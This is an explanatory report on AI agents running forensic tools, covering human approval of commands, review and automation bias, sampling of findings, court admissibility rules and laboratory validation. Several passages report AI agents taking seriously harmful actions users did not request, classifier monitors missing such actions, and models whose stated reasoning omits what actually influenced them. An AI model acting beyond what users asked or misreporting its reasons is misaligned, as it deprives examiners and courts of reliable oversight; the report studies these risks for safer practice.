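**Explaining** the agent's reasons is the hardest of the three. OpenClaw's transcripts can include the model's reasoning, but the provider decides how much of it to return. Gruber and Hilgert report that the providers of Claude and Gemini models return summaries and withhold or encrypt the full reasoning. They found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash insightful, but cite studies in which models often failed to mention the clues that had influenced their answers. A plausible stated reason may therefore not be the cause of the action.

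An agent's explanation may not help someone follow the facts. In a separate part of their study, Yun and colleagues added the agents' explanations to the tool logs and asked readers where a value had appeared earlier. Luna's score fell from 60 to 55 out of 64, and Sonnet's from 64 to 63. The explanations improved neither score, but the drops are too small to show that the explanations did harm.

To test whether an input, such as a memo on the laptop, misled the agent, an examiner can rerun the analysis several times with it and several times without it. A consistent difference would suggest that the input mattered. This test takes many runs and may be inconclusive. Yun and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to remove a suspicious input from the one run that qualified. The agent's original misstep didn't recur in two runs with the input or in two without it, so it remained unclear whether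 the input had caused the misstep.

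## Surveys and studies of human approval and review

A good log lets a person check an agent's work, but somebody still has to do the checking. The examiner can approve each command before it runs, compare a finding with the raw tool output behind it, or have a second person examine the evidence again, ideally with a different tool. These checks catch different errors:

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
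|---|---|---|
| Approval before a command runs | A repair program aimed at the image, or a lookup that would alert the suspect | A harmless command whose output the model then misreads |
| Comparison of a finding with raw output | An invented indicator, a misread date, or a claim that goes beyond the data | Evidence the agent never looked at, and faults in the tool |
| Independent re-examination | Missed evidence, a faulty parser, or another plausible interpretation | Damage already done, and mistakes that both examinations share |

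Suppose the agent reports that the departing employee wrote the customer list on 9 May, when that date is only the file's creation time. An examiner would have been right to approve the command that read the file's dates, because it was harmless, and would see the mistake on opening the command's output. But if the employee also emailed the list to himself and the agent never searched the mailbox, only a fresh examination could find the email.

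Of these checks, only approval can prevent irreversible harm. Comparison and re-examination come later, but they can correct the conclusion. Both also depend on what the reviewer opens, and Breitinger and colleagues warn that human review fails where there is a perception gap between the examiner and the model.

### Surveys of use and trust

According to Magnet Forensics' *State of Enterprise DFIR Report*, 68% of practitioners used AI in their investigations in 2026, up from 20% in 2024. Magnet, which sells forensic software with AI features, surveyed more than 360 people in the private sector. A year earlier, Magnet's *Enterprise turns to AI for speed and accuracy in DFIR* reported 94%, up from 21% the year before. The drop from 94% to 68% seems more likely to come from a change in the question or the respondents than from practitioners giving up AI.

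"Using AI" also covers much more than agents. In the 2025 survey, the most common use was classifying data such as text and pictures (64.7%), and 43.8% of respondents drafted reports with AI. Neither use requires a model to run commands, so the 68% doesn't show how many practitioners let an agent use forensic tools.

Magnet Forensics' *AI in enterprise DFIR* reports that respondents who hadn't adopted AI worried about the validity of results, legal exposure and the handling of sensitive data. Respondents also rated evidence collection, initial case assessment and data analysis as the tasks that most need human intuition. Agents such as Protocol SIFT perform much of that analysis. Magnet concludes that waiting to adopt AI is increasingly risky, which favours its own products.

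Hargreaves, Breitinger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 122 practitioners between March and May 2024 for *DFPulse*, an academic study. Most worked in law enforcement or government. Of the 64 who described their use of AI, 17 said they used none, 25 said they used it to sort pictures and other media, and six said they used it to write code or database queries.

Practitioners in the same survey could give several answers about how they validate the results of their forensic tools. About half (50.8%) checked individual results by hand, 39.3% relied on the vendor's testing, and 6.6% didn't consider validation at all. Four wrote in that they used a second tool and two wrote in peer review, but both are probably more common, because respondents had to add these answers themselves. Vendor testing is a weaker basis for trusting an agent than for trusting a conventional tool, because the vendor can't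 test in advance the commands the agent will choose in a particular case.

More recent academic work covers a neighbouring profession, the staff of security operations centres, who monitor an organisation's systems for attacks. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 of them from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as reports, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Conventional tools produce too many false alarms for these teams, but with language models the interviewees worried more that analysts would rely on the model too much and miss attacks. The researchers excluded people without experience of language models, so the interviews can't show how many practitioners use them.

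Records of what analysts do are better evidence than their opinions. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) summarises an analysis of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to language models over ten months. The analysts mainly asked for help interpreting technical data and wording messages, and they made the decisions themselves. An agent that chooses its own commands takes over some of those decisions.

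No academic survey published in 2025 or 2026 seems to cover how working forensic examiners use agents. Chauhan (2026) surveyed academics in forensics and related fields. Meconi (2026), in *[AIAct] Compliance in Digital Forensics*, was still recruiting practitioners in April for a survey at the University of Groningen and the Netherlands Forensic Institute.

### How people respond to approval prompts

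The best data on approvals come from coding agents, especially Claude Code, which Protocol SIFT runs on. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

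If only one command in a hundred deserved a refusal, a careful user would accept 99%, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. To measure attention directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work in a test environment without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

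Anthropic also tested the same commands on its automatic classifier, a second model that reviews the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943.

These results favour a feature that Anthropic was about to make the default, and the testers had no projects of their own to lose. An examiner guarding evidence may pay more attention. But many forensic mistakes are harder to spot than the planted commands. For example, an examiner might overlook a missing `--read-only` in a `losetup` command.

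Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users weren't randomly assigned to either mode, so differences in users or tasks may explain part of the gap.

### "Allow all" and automatic approval

Many users turn off approval prompts. Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option disables all of them. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in this mode, and that 62% of users have used it or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python script, which is nearly the same as allowing everything, because a script can delete files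 or contact a server.

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with the classifier. Anthropic explains that reads and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier. For most other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' output, so text planted in a file can't reach it directly. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent.

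The exemption for project files suits programmers, who can usually restore an earlier version of their code. If a laboratory kept its working copy of the image in the project folder, the agent could edit it without any check, so the image belongs outside that folder. The laboratory can also add its own rules to block actions such as attaching an image without write protection.

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen another default. A laboratory should therefore set the mode deliberately and record it with each examination. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes the agent makes to live infrastructure.

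### The load of 773 approvals

The contest winner Mulder made 773 tool calls in one investigation. If an examiner had spent 30 seconds approving each one, the approvals alone would have taken about 6.4 hours. Thirty seconds is little time to read a long command and check its paths. More than 700 of the prompts would also have come after the point at which Anthropic's testers were catching about one dangerous command in twenty.

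The examiner has far fewer commands to review if the harness requires approval only for those that write outside the output folder, run new code or reach the network. If 40 of the 773 calls fell into these groups, reviewing each for two minutes would take 80 minutes. Read-only typed tools could run without approval once someone has tested them.

Approving a plan may also hold people's attention better than approving single commands. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. Some users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rate isn't evidence that they catch more dangers. But a plan lets an examiner see at once which images the agent will open, which tools it will run and what it will leave out. The harness has to keep the agent to the plan, because otherwise the approval covers only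 what the agent intended to do.

### Automation bias

Comparing a finding with the raw output seems easier than judging hundreds of commands, but the reviewer has usually read the agent's answer first and may be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In the laptop case, accepting the wrong date would be an error of commission, and never searching the mailbox because the agent hadn't mentioned it would be an error of omission.

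*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

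Forensic examiners may do better than mammogram readers on simple facts, because they can confirm a file's date by opening the output, whereas a second look at a mammogram still requires judgement. They have no such advantage when they judge whether a process is malicious. Fingerprint examiners, whose work also requires judgement, have shown signs of the bias. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a study in which researchers shuffled the ranked list of candidates from a fingerprint database. Examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top of the shuffled list.

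People can also trust a machine too little. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computer science students tended to disagree with security recommendations when they came from an AI. A reviewer with that attitude might reject a correct finding, so a low rate of agreement with the agent doesn't prove careful review.

*Trusting the Tool* also summarises research on how to reduce over-reliance. People rely on a machine less when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. An examiner could therefore open the cited output first, write down what it shows, and only then read the agent's finding. A link to the exact line makes this quick. A persuasive paragraph about the agent's reasoning may increase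 over-reliance.

No published experiment appears to have measured how many of an agent's false findings digital forensic examiners catch when they review its work. The volunteers who rated CyberSleuth's reports saw only successful investigations. *AI Can Write the Report. But Can It Validate the Evidence?* (Lyu, 2026) describes an experiment on a phone case in which timestamps were difficult to interpret, but the experiment tested whether the agent would question its tools' results.

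The closest study, cited in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, examined incident summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries written entirely by a model often left out critical details or contained errors. Writing summaries together with a model could reduce analysts' effort and make the summaries more readable and consistent. Because a readable summary can still be wrong, a laboratory could test its own reviewers by adding a few false findings to practice cases and counting how many they notice.

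### Examiners who disagree with each other

Having a second person re-examine an agent's work would be a simple test of the agent if competent people reliably reached the same result. Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror tested whether they do, with 53 digital forensic examiners from eight countries. The Justice Gap's *Digital forensic evidence relied upon in court* reports that each examiner received the same 3-gigabyte evidence file, about a leak of confidential information, and had four to five hours to analyse it and write a report. The examiners worked alone, according to Criminal Legal News.

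Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* describes a study in which examiners' results had low consistency and information about the context of the case influenced what they observed. The task was artificial and shorter than many examinations, and none of the examiners had an AI agent. Even so, a disagreement between an examiner and an agent doesn't by itself show which of them is wrong, so both have to go back to the data.

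A second examiner who knows that the agent suspects the employee may notice different traces from one who knows only the question. *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence* draws on Dror's work to explain how a small bias early in an investigation can "snowball", and why reviewers should work blind. The second examiner should therefore receive the image, the question and the limits of the search, but not the agent's report.

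People can also examine the evidence first and use the agent as the second examiner, which protects the first examination from automation bias. In Cellebrite's *AI For Investigations* (2026), Bruce Keeble of the advisory firm Interpath says his team had spent months working out who was involved in suspected financial wrongdoing. Cellebrite's Genesis product then found the same information in minutes, which he says helped validate the team's findings. However, the account is a customer's testimonial, and agreement between the team and Genesis doesn't show what both missed.

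### What a random sample can show

A reviewer with too many findings may be tempted to check a random sample. Suppose an agent reports 100 findings, five of them false, and the examiner checks 20. The sample contains no false finding only if all five are among the 80 that the examiner leaves out:

P(no false finding in the sample) = (80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32

The examiner therefore has about a 68% chance of sampling at least one false finding. Raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of 45. On average, the sample of 20 contains one of the five false findings, so the other four would stay in the report unless the examiner checked more findings after catching the first.

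An examiner may also see a false finding without recognising it as false. If the examiner recognises each one only half the time, independently of the others, the chance of catching at least one falls from 68% to about 41%.

A random sample is useful for estimating how often an agent errs, but the calculation treats all findings as equally important. The conclusion that the employee took the customer list might depend on only five:

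1. The list reached the laptop on 9 May.
2. Someone was logged in to the employee's account at the time.
3. The employee was the person using the laptop.
4. Someone connected a particular USB stick that day.
5. The stick holds a copy of the list.

If any one of these five essential findings is false, the conclusion may fail, and a random sample of 20 from all 100 findings has only a 20% chance of including that one. Even if each finding were 95% reliable and the errors were independent, there would be about a 23% chance that at least one of the five was false. The examiner should therefore check all five against the evidence, along with a random sample of 20 from the other 95. At 30 minutes for each essential finding and ten minutes for each sampled one, this would take just under six hours, compared with almost 17 hours to check all 100 at ten minutes each.

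Negative findings need a different check. If the agent reports that the employee never emailed the list, no line of output proves it. The examiner has to see which mailboxes and dates the agent searched and then run a separate search, preferably with another tool.

### The case for less review

Strict review can hold an agent to a standard that people don't meet. In *AI in digital forensics*, a sponsored article, Brandon Epstein of Magnet Forensics argues that tired examiners under time pressure miss evidence too, and that laboratories accept their variation as professional judgement. He proposes comparing AI-assisted review with human-only review under real working conditions. That is the right comparison despite the article's sponsorship, and the low consistency among Sunde and Dror's examiners supports his point about variation. One reason to check the agent remains, which is that laboratories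 using the same model may all repeat the same mistake, whereas two examiners often make different ones.

Review also causes delays. During an attack, a responder who checks every finding before isolating a machine may produce an accurate report but lose the company's data. In a police laboratory, hours spent on trivial findings delay the next case. The amount of review should therefore depend on the consequences of a mistake and whether anyone could correct it later.

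### Review by stakes

Some programmers already vary their review in this way. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai uses auto mode for all his own coding but goes back to reviewing each action when the work affects other teams. A forensic laboratory could use a procedure like the following, which nobody has yet tested on real cases:

| | Live triage during an attack | Internal inquiry | Criminal case |
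|---|---|---|---|
| **Before commands run** | Tested collection queries and reversible isolation of ordinary laptops start at once. A person approves everything else. | The examiner approves a plan, then any command that writes outside the output folder, runs new code or uses the network. | As in an internal inquiry, but with no network access. |
| **Findings against raw output** | The responder checks the finding behind the next major action and leaves the rest until the attack is under control. | The examiner checks every finding that carries the conclusion and a random sample of the others. | The examiner checks every finding that goes into the report. |
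| **Re-examination** | A colleague reviews the incident afterwards. | A second tool repeats the central findings. | A second examiner, who hasn't seen the agent's conclusion, examines the central questions. |

In live triage, even a responder in a hurry should check the evidence before wiping a machine.

If the company intends to dismiss the employee based on an internal inquiry, the examiner should also look for evidence in his favour, such as a manager's request that he take the records home. The agent may not have searched for such evidence if it was asked only whether he copied the records.

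In a criminal case, the examiner has to be able to defend each finding personally. Casey, Jones and colleagues (2026) call the responsibility to evaluate and validate results "non-delegable" in the abstract of a working session for practitioners. They also say that a model shouldn't drive the decision about whether a picture or video depicts a child. An agent might still sort such files so that an examiner can view the likeliest ones sooner, as long as the examiner also checks enough of the rest to know what the sorting missed.

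A break-in case that starts as live triage may lead to a dismissal and then to a prosecution, and the quick checks made during the attack won't be enough for either. The responder should save memory captures, raw outputs and logs from the beginning, because a later examiner can repeat a hurried analysis but can't recreate a machine's state after it has been cleaned and restarted.

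## Legal rules and laboratory standards

A laboratory can choose its own review procedure, but a court may still reject the result, and an accreditation body may find that nobody properly tested the method. Most of the rules and standards that courts and accreditation bodies apply don't mention AI agents, so agent-assisted findings fall under older rules for experts, machine output and test methods. These documents set out what a laboratory has to show, but they are not evidence that laboratories comply or that compliance prevents mistakes.

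### The laptop case in a US federal court

Suppose the company sues its former employee in a US federal court. Different parts of its evidence fall under different Federal Rules of Evidence:

| What the company offers | Rule | What it has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The image of the laptop's drive | 902(14) | A qualified person certifies that a digital identification process, normally a hash comparison, matches the copy to the original |
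| The Sleuth Kit's output, with a creation time of 9 May | 901(b)(9) with a witness, or 902(13) with a certificate | The program produces an accurate result |
| The opinion that someone copied the list onto the laptop that day | 702 | A qualified expert reached it by reliable methods, reliably applied |

Rule 901 sets a low standard for authenticity. The company needs only enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the company claims it is. The certificates, available since December 2017 according to Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence*, let the company prove this without calling a witness. The opponent can still argue that the information is unreliable.

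A harness's log could enter the case the same way, as a system's record of the commands that ran. Whoever signed the certificate would have to know that the harness records accurately, which is an obstacle given the omissions Dai and colleagues found. A valid certificate would authenticate the log, but it wouldn't show that any conclusion the agent had written there was reliable.

An opinion has to meet Rule 702. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), the party offering the expert must show that, more likely than not:

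- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury
- the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of them to the case

The committee notes printed with the rule list five factors from *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision: whether the technique can be or has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, whether it has standards and controls, and whether it is generally accepted in the field. The error rate is the hardest to establish for an agent, because published tests rarely cover the same model, harness and type of case as the investigation.

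The notes also quote an appeals court's ruling that any unreliable step makes the testimony inadmissible, even if the expert misapplied a sound method. Testimony based on an agent's use of a well-tested tool on the wrong partition would be inadmissible under that ruling. Courts may also exclude an opinion that goes too far beyond the data or ignores an obvious alternative explanation. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) adds that, since a 2023 amendment, the judge should check that the expert doesn't overstate the conclusion. For example, an expert might be allowed to testify that someone copied the list on 9 May, but not that the employee copied it.

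None of this requires the company to prove that its expert is right. According to the notes, exclusion is the exception, and the opposing party should challenge shaky but admissible testimony through cross-examination and contrary evidence. A judge could therefore admit an agent-assisted opinion that the employee's expert then shows to be wrong.

In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an expert in a criminal trial may not pass on another analyst's testimonial statements to the jury when the defendant can't confront that analyst. This rule may apply if prosecutors call a colleague to testify in place of the examiner who checked the agent's work.

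### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies when an expert testifies. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). In civil cases, AI output usually only has to be relevant and authenticated, according to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026).

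The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The version it published for comment in August 2025 applied Rule 702's reliability standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. After the comments, the committee narrowed the draft to artificial intelligence and added a duty to notify the other side. The party offering the evidence would now ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

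The committee's draft note explains what a judge would normally consider:

- whether the input data were good enough, including how well the training data represent the people in the case
- whether anyone validated the process in similar circumstances
- which records the system keeps and deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether independent bodies evaluated the system and the opponent could get access to it
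- whether the opponent received enough information about how and why it works

The note advises judges to find, in most cases, that a method hasn't been shown to be reliable if nobody can explain how the system reached its result. An expert could overcome this by describing how the developers trained the system and by producing validation studies that show a low error rate. An agent's conclusions would probably depend on that exception.

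The US Department of Justice opposes the rule. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes its view that "Rule 707 would serve little purpose" because other rules already apply. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that plaintiffs' lawyers feared the first draft would also cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Others objected that hiring technical experts would favour wealthy parties. On the other side, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

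Rule 707 is not law. In May 2026 the committee decided to consult technical experts before sending the revised draft out for comment. At the consultation on 15 October, panellists struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). The distinction is particularly hard to draw for a forensic agent, because an ordinary program produces a file's date while a model decides which file to examine and what the date means. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). A laboratory can still use the draft note as a list of questions a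 sceptical judge might ask.

### Decisions on AI-assisted evidence

No published court decision appears to concern the findings of an agent that ran forensic tools. The nearest cases involve simpler uses of AI.

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), an expert in a New York estate dispute used Microsoft's Copilot to check a damages calculation but couldn't recall his prompt. The judge put a similar question to Copilot on three court computers and got three different answers, from about $948,000 to just over $951,000. The variation was only 0.3%, but it was enough to make the judge doubt the tool. The judge ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that the court must hold a hearing before admitting it.

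In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a Washington State judge refused to admit a phone video that the defence had enhanced with AI software, because forensic video analysts had not generally accepted the method. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight* (2025), a federal judge in New York allowed the testimony of an expert who had consulted ChatGPT only after writing his report and could support his opinion without it.

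These are trial court rulings, so they don't bind other judges. According to Baker Botts, only a handful of courts have decided which of an expert's prompts the other side may see. An examiner who keeps every prompt can comply however a court rules on this, unlike the expert in *Weber*.

### England and Wales

The Forensic Science Regulator's Code of Practice has statutory force in England and Wales under the Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021. It took effect in October 2023, and a revised version replaced it in October 2025. The Code defines forensic activities by the work done, such as recovering and analysing data from digital storage devices, so it still applies when examiners use an AI agent. For much of this work, it requires accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories.

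A forensic unit has to validate a method before using it in casework. It must establish what the users of the results need, assess the risks, set acceptance criteria in advance, test the method against them and report its limitations. For the laptop, a requirement such as "reports the creation time of a named file correctly and doesn't describe it as the date of writing" could be tested on disk images with known contents. "Helps examiners work faster" would not be a useful requirement for judging accuracy.

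Breaching the Code isn't an offence in itself and doesn't automatically exclude the evidence, but under the Act a court may take the breach into account. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2023) also commits police forces to uses of AI that are lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust. It doesn't include a test for whether an agent is robust enough.

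Courts in England and Wales also presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice asked for views on this presumption in January 2025, after the scandal in which the Post Office prosecuted its branch managers using evidence from faulty accounting software. The presumption is a poor fit for language models, because an agent can reach a false conclusion even when the system is working as its developers intended.

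### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, attaches its main duties to "high-risk" uses. Annex III lists five in law enforcement, where authorities or those acting for them use AI to:

1. assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime
2. serve as a polygraph or similar tool
3. evaluate the reliability of evidence in an investigation or prosecution
4. assess the risk that a person will offend or reoffend, where this isn't based solely on profiling
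5. profile people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes

An agent that judged whether someone had forged a file's dates would probably be evaluating the reliability of evidence. Mapping a suspect's movements and contacts, as Cellebrite's Guardian Investigate does with phones, could count as profiling. Article 6 exempts some systems that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, which may include listing the deleted files in an image. It never exempts a system that profiles people.

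The company's own inquiry isn't law enforcement. But Annex III separately covers AI used to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour or for decisions about dismissal, so an agent that investigates employees might be high-risk for that reason.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider normally sets. A police laboratory that connects a general-purpose agent to forensic tools may change that purpose. If the new purpose is high-risk, Article 25 makes the laboratory the provider. It is then responsible for technical documentation, risk management and a conformity assessment, as well as for its own use of the system.

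Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that people can trace how the system worked and identify risks. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Criminal proceedings often last much longer, so a laboratory should keep the logs with the case file. Article 12 doesn't specify a hash chain or a second record outside the harness, so a log could comply and still be open to the tampering that Ali and colleagues describe.

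Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness alone may not help them much. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions could have disregarded them.

These duties were originally set to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Until then, a European laboratory can't cite the Act's high-risk duties as already binding on its supplier.

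### Validation of a method that varies

ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to validate methods it develops itself, non-standard methods, and standard methods that it modifies or uses outside their intended scope. A method that uses an agent harness will almost always need validation under this rule. The laboratory has to record its requirements, its test procedure, the results and a statement that the method is fit for its intended use. Accreditation means that outside assessors have examined a laboratory's competence for a defined scope of work. It doesn't certify individual findings, and accreditation for imaging phones doesn't cover analysing them with an agent.

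The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a US body of practitioners, advises testing new, revised or reconfigured tools, techniques and procedures before using them in casework. In its guidance on error mitigation, SWGDE says that conventional forensic software tends to fail systematically, so a single error rate can mislead, and finding the conditions that cause the failure is more useful.

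An agent makes both systematic and random errors. Suppose a laboratory gives an agent 60 test images and runs it five times on each. The agent misinterprets the file dates on three images in every run, and on ten others in only one run each. That makes 25 wrong answers in 300 runs, or 8.3%. Taking the majority answer for each image would correct the ten but leave the other three wrong. The laboratory would have to study those three to find out what they have in common.

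The 300 runs also aren't equivalent to 300 cases. If a method has a true error rate of p, the chance that it makes no mistake on n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. A laboratory therefore needs 59 cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. Few laboratories have that many realistic images with known answers. Laboratories could share their images, as long as the answers aren't made public, where they could end up in models' training data.

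Test tasks must also resemble the casework. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two studies from a neighbouring field. In one, GPT-4o answered 91.25% of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity correctly, compared with an average of 72.24% for human experts. In the other, models had to sort reports, search for context and write up threats as analysts do. None met the analysts' standard on complex threat actors or report quality.

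### Separate tools or the whole harness

A laboratory could validate each forensic tool and treat the agent as another user. Many of the tests already exist, including NIST's, and they remain valid when the agent's model changes. They also help locate faults. If the Sleuth Kit returns the right date and the report contains a wrong one, the error must have occurred after the tool ran.

Testing the tools alone would not catch errors in which the agent chooses the wrong file, skips a mailbox or misreads correct output. Only a test of the complete harness, from the examiner's request to the finding, can detect these errors, and it must use the same model, prompts, tools and settings that the laboratory will use in casework. The SANS workstation, for instance, includes many well-tested tools, but SANS warns that nobody has validated Protocol SIFT for forensic soundness.

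The disadvantage is that the result applies only to that combination. Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory that changes a validated method has to determine the effect of the change, and must validate again if the change affects the original validation. With a conventional tool, release notes and a few targeted tests may settle this. With a new model, nobody can tell in advance which answers will differ. A laboratory could use rules like these:

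| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of one forensic tool | That tool's tests, and the harness tests that use it |
| New or updated model | All harness tests |
| Edited prompt, tool description or model setting | All harness tests, unless the laboratory has defined in advance which edits need fewer |
| No announced change to a hosted model | A short set of control cases at regular intervals |

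Laboratories need control cases because a supplier can change a hosted model or the software around it without the laboratory noticing. Control cases detect only large changes, and a small set may miss even those. If the error rate rose from 5% to 20%, a laboratory running 60 cases would expect about 12 errors instead of three, which is hard to miss. With five cases it would expect about one error, which could easily occur by chance at the old rate.

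A laboratory that runs its model locally controls when the model changes. If the model is hosted, the laboratory can request a fixed version if the supplier offers one, but the supplier may later withdraw it. The defence then can't rerun the agent, and the saved prompts and raw outputs become the only record of how it worked. If the model changes during a case, the laboratory should stop using the agent on that case until it has repeated the tests, and the report should identify the version used for each finding.

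### A lead or the evidence itself

How much validation a laboratory needs depends on what it intends to offer in court. Suppose the agent points to a customer list, and the examiner opens the file's entry, confirms the dates with a second tool and works out what they mean. If the examiner then testifies about the dates and gives an opinion based on them, the court needs to know that the tools are accurate and the reasoning is sound. It has much less reason to examine the agent, because the agent only supplied a lead, and a false lead would just waste some of the examiner's time.

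However, the agent might read 200,000 messages and conclude that two employees planned the leak together. If the laboratory offers that conclusion because no person has read all the messages, the agent's inference is itself the evidence. Under Rule 702, the expert would then have to show that this harness draws such inferences reliably in similar cases.

Research can't yet supply much of that proof. Palmieri and colleagues reviewed 74 studies, mostly on gathering intelligence from public sources. More than 20 of the studies named invented output as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete system in that field produced it. The rate was 4%, under favourable conditions that others can't reproduce. Palmieri and colleagues conclude that the most defensible arrangement for now is to let models collect and sort material while analysts remain responsible for verification and reporting.

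Some findings fall between these two uses. An examiner may find the agent's argument convincing and sign it as a personal opinion. A practical test is whether the examiner could defend the opinion from the raw data without the agent's report, as the expert in *Ferlito* could without ChatGPT. If not, the examiner is presenting the agent's inference as their own.

Even if the agent is used only to find leads, the laboratory also needs to know what it misses. If the examiner testifies that the laptop contains no message from the manager approving the copy, and only the agent searched for one, the agent's recall is part of the evidence. In criminal cases in England and Wales, investigators must pursue reasonable lines of inquiry that point away from the suspect as well as towards the suspect. If the agent misses the manager's message, the police and the defence may never read it, so a laboratory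 that relies on the agent alone for such searches needs to test its recall on them.
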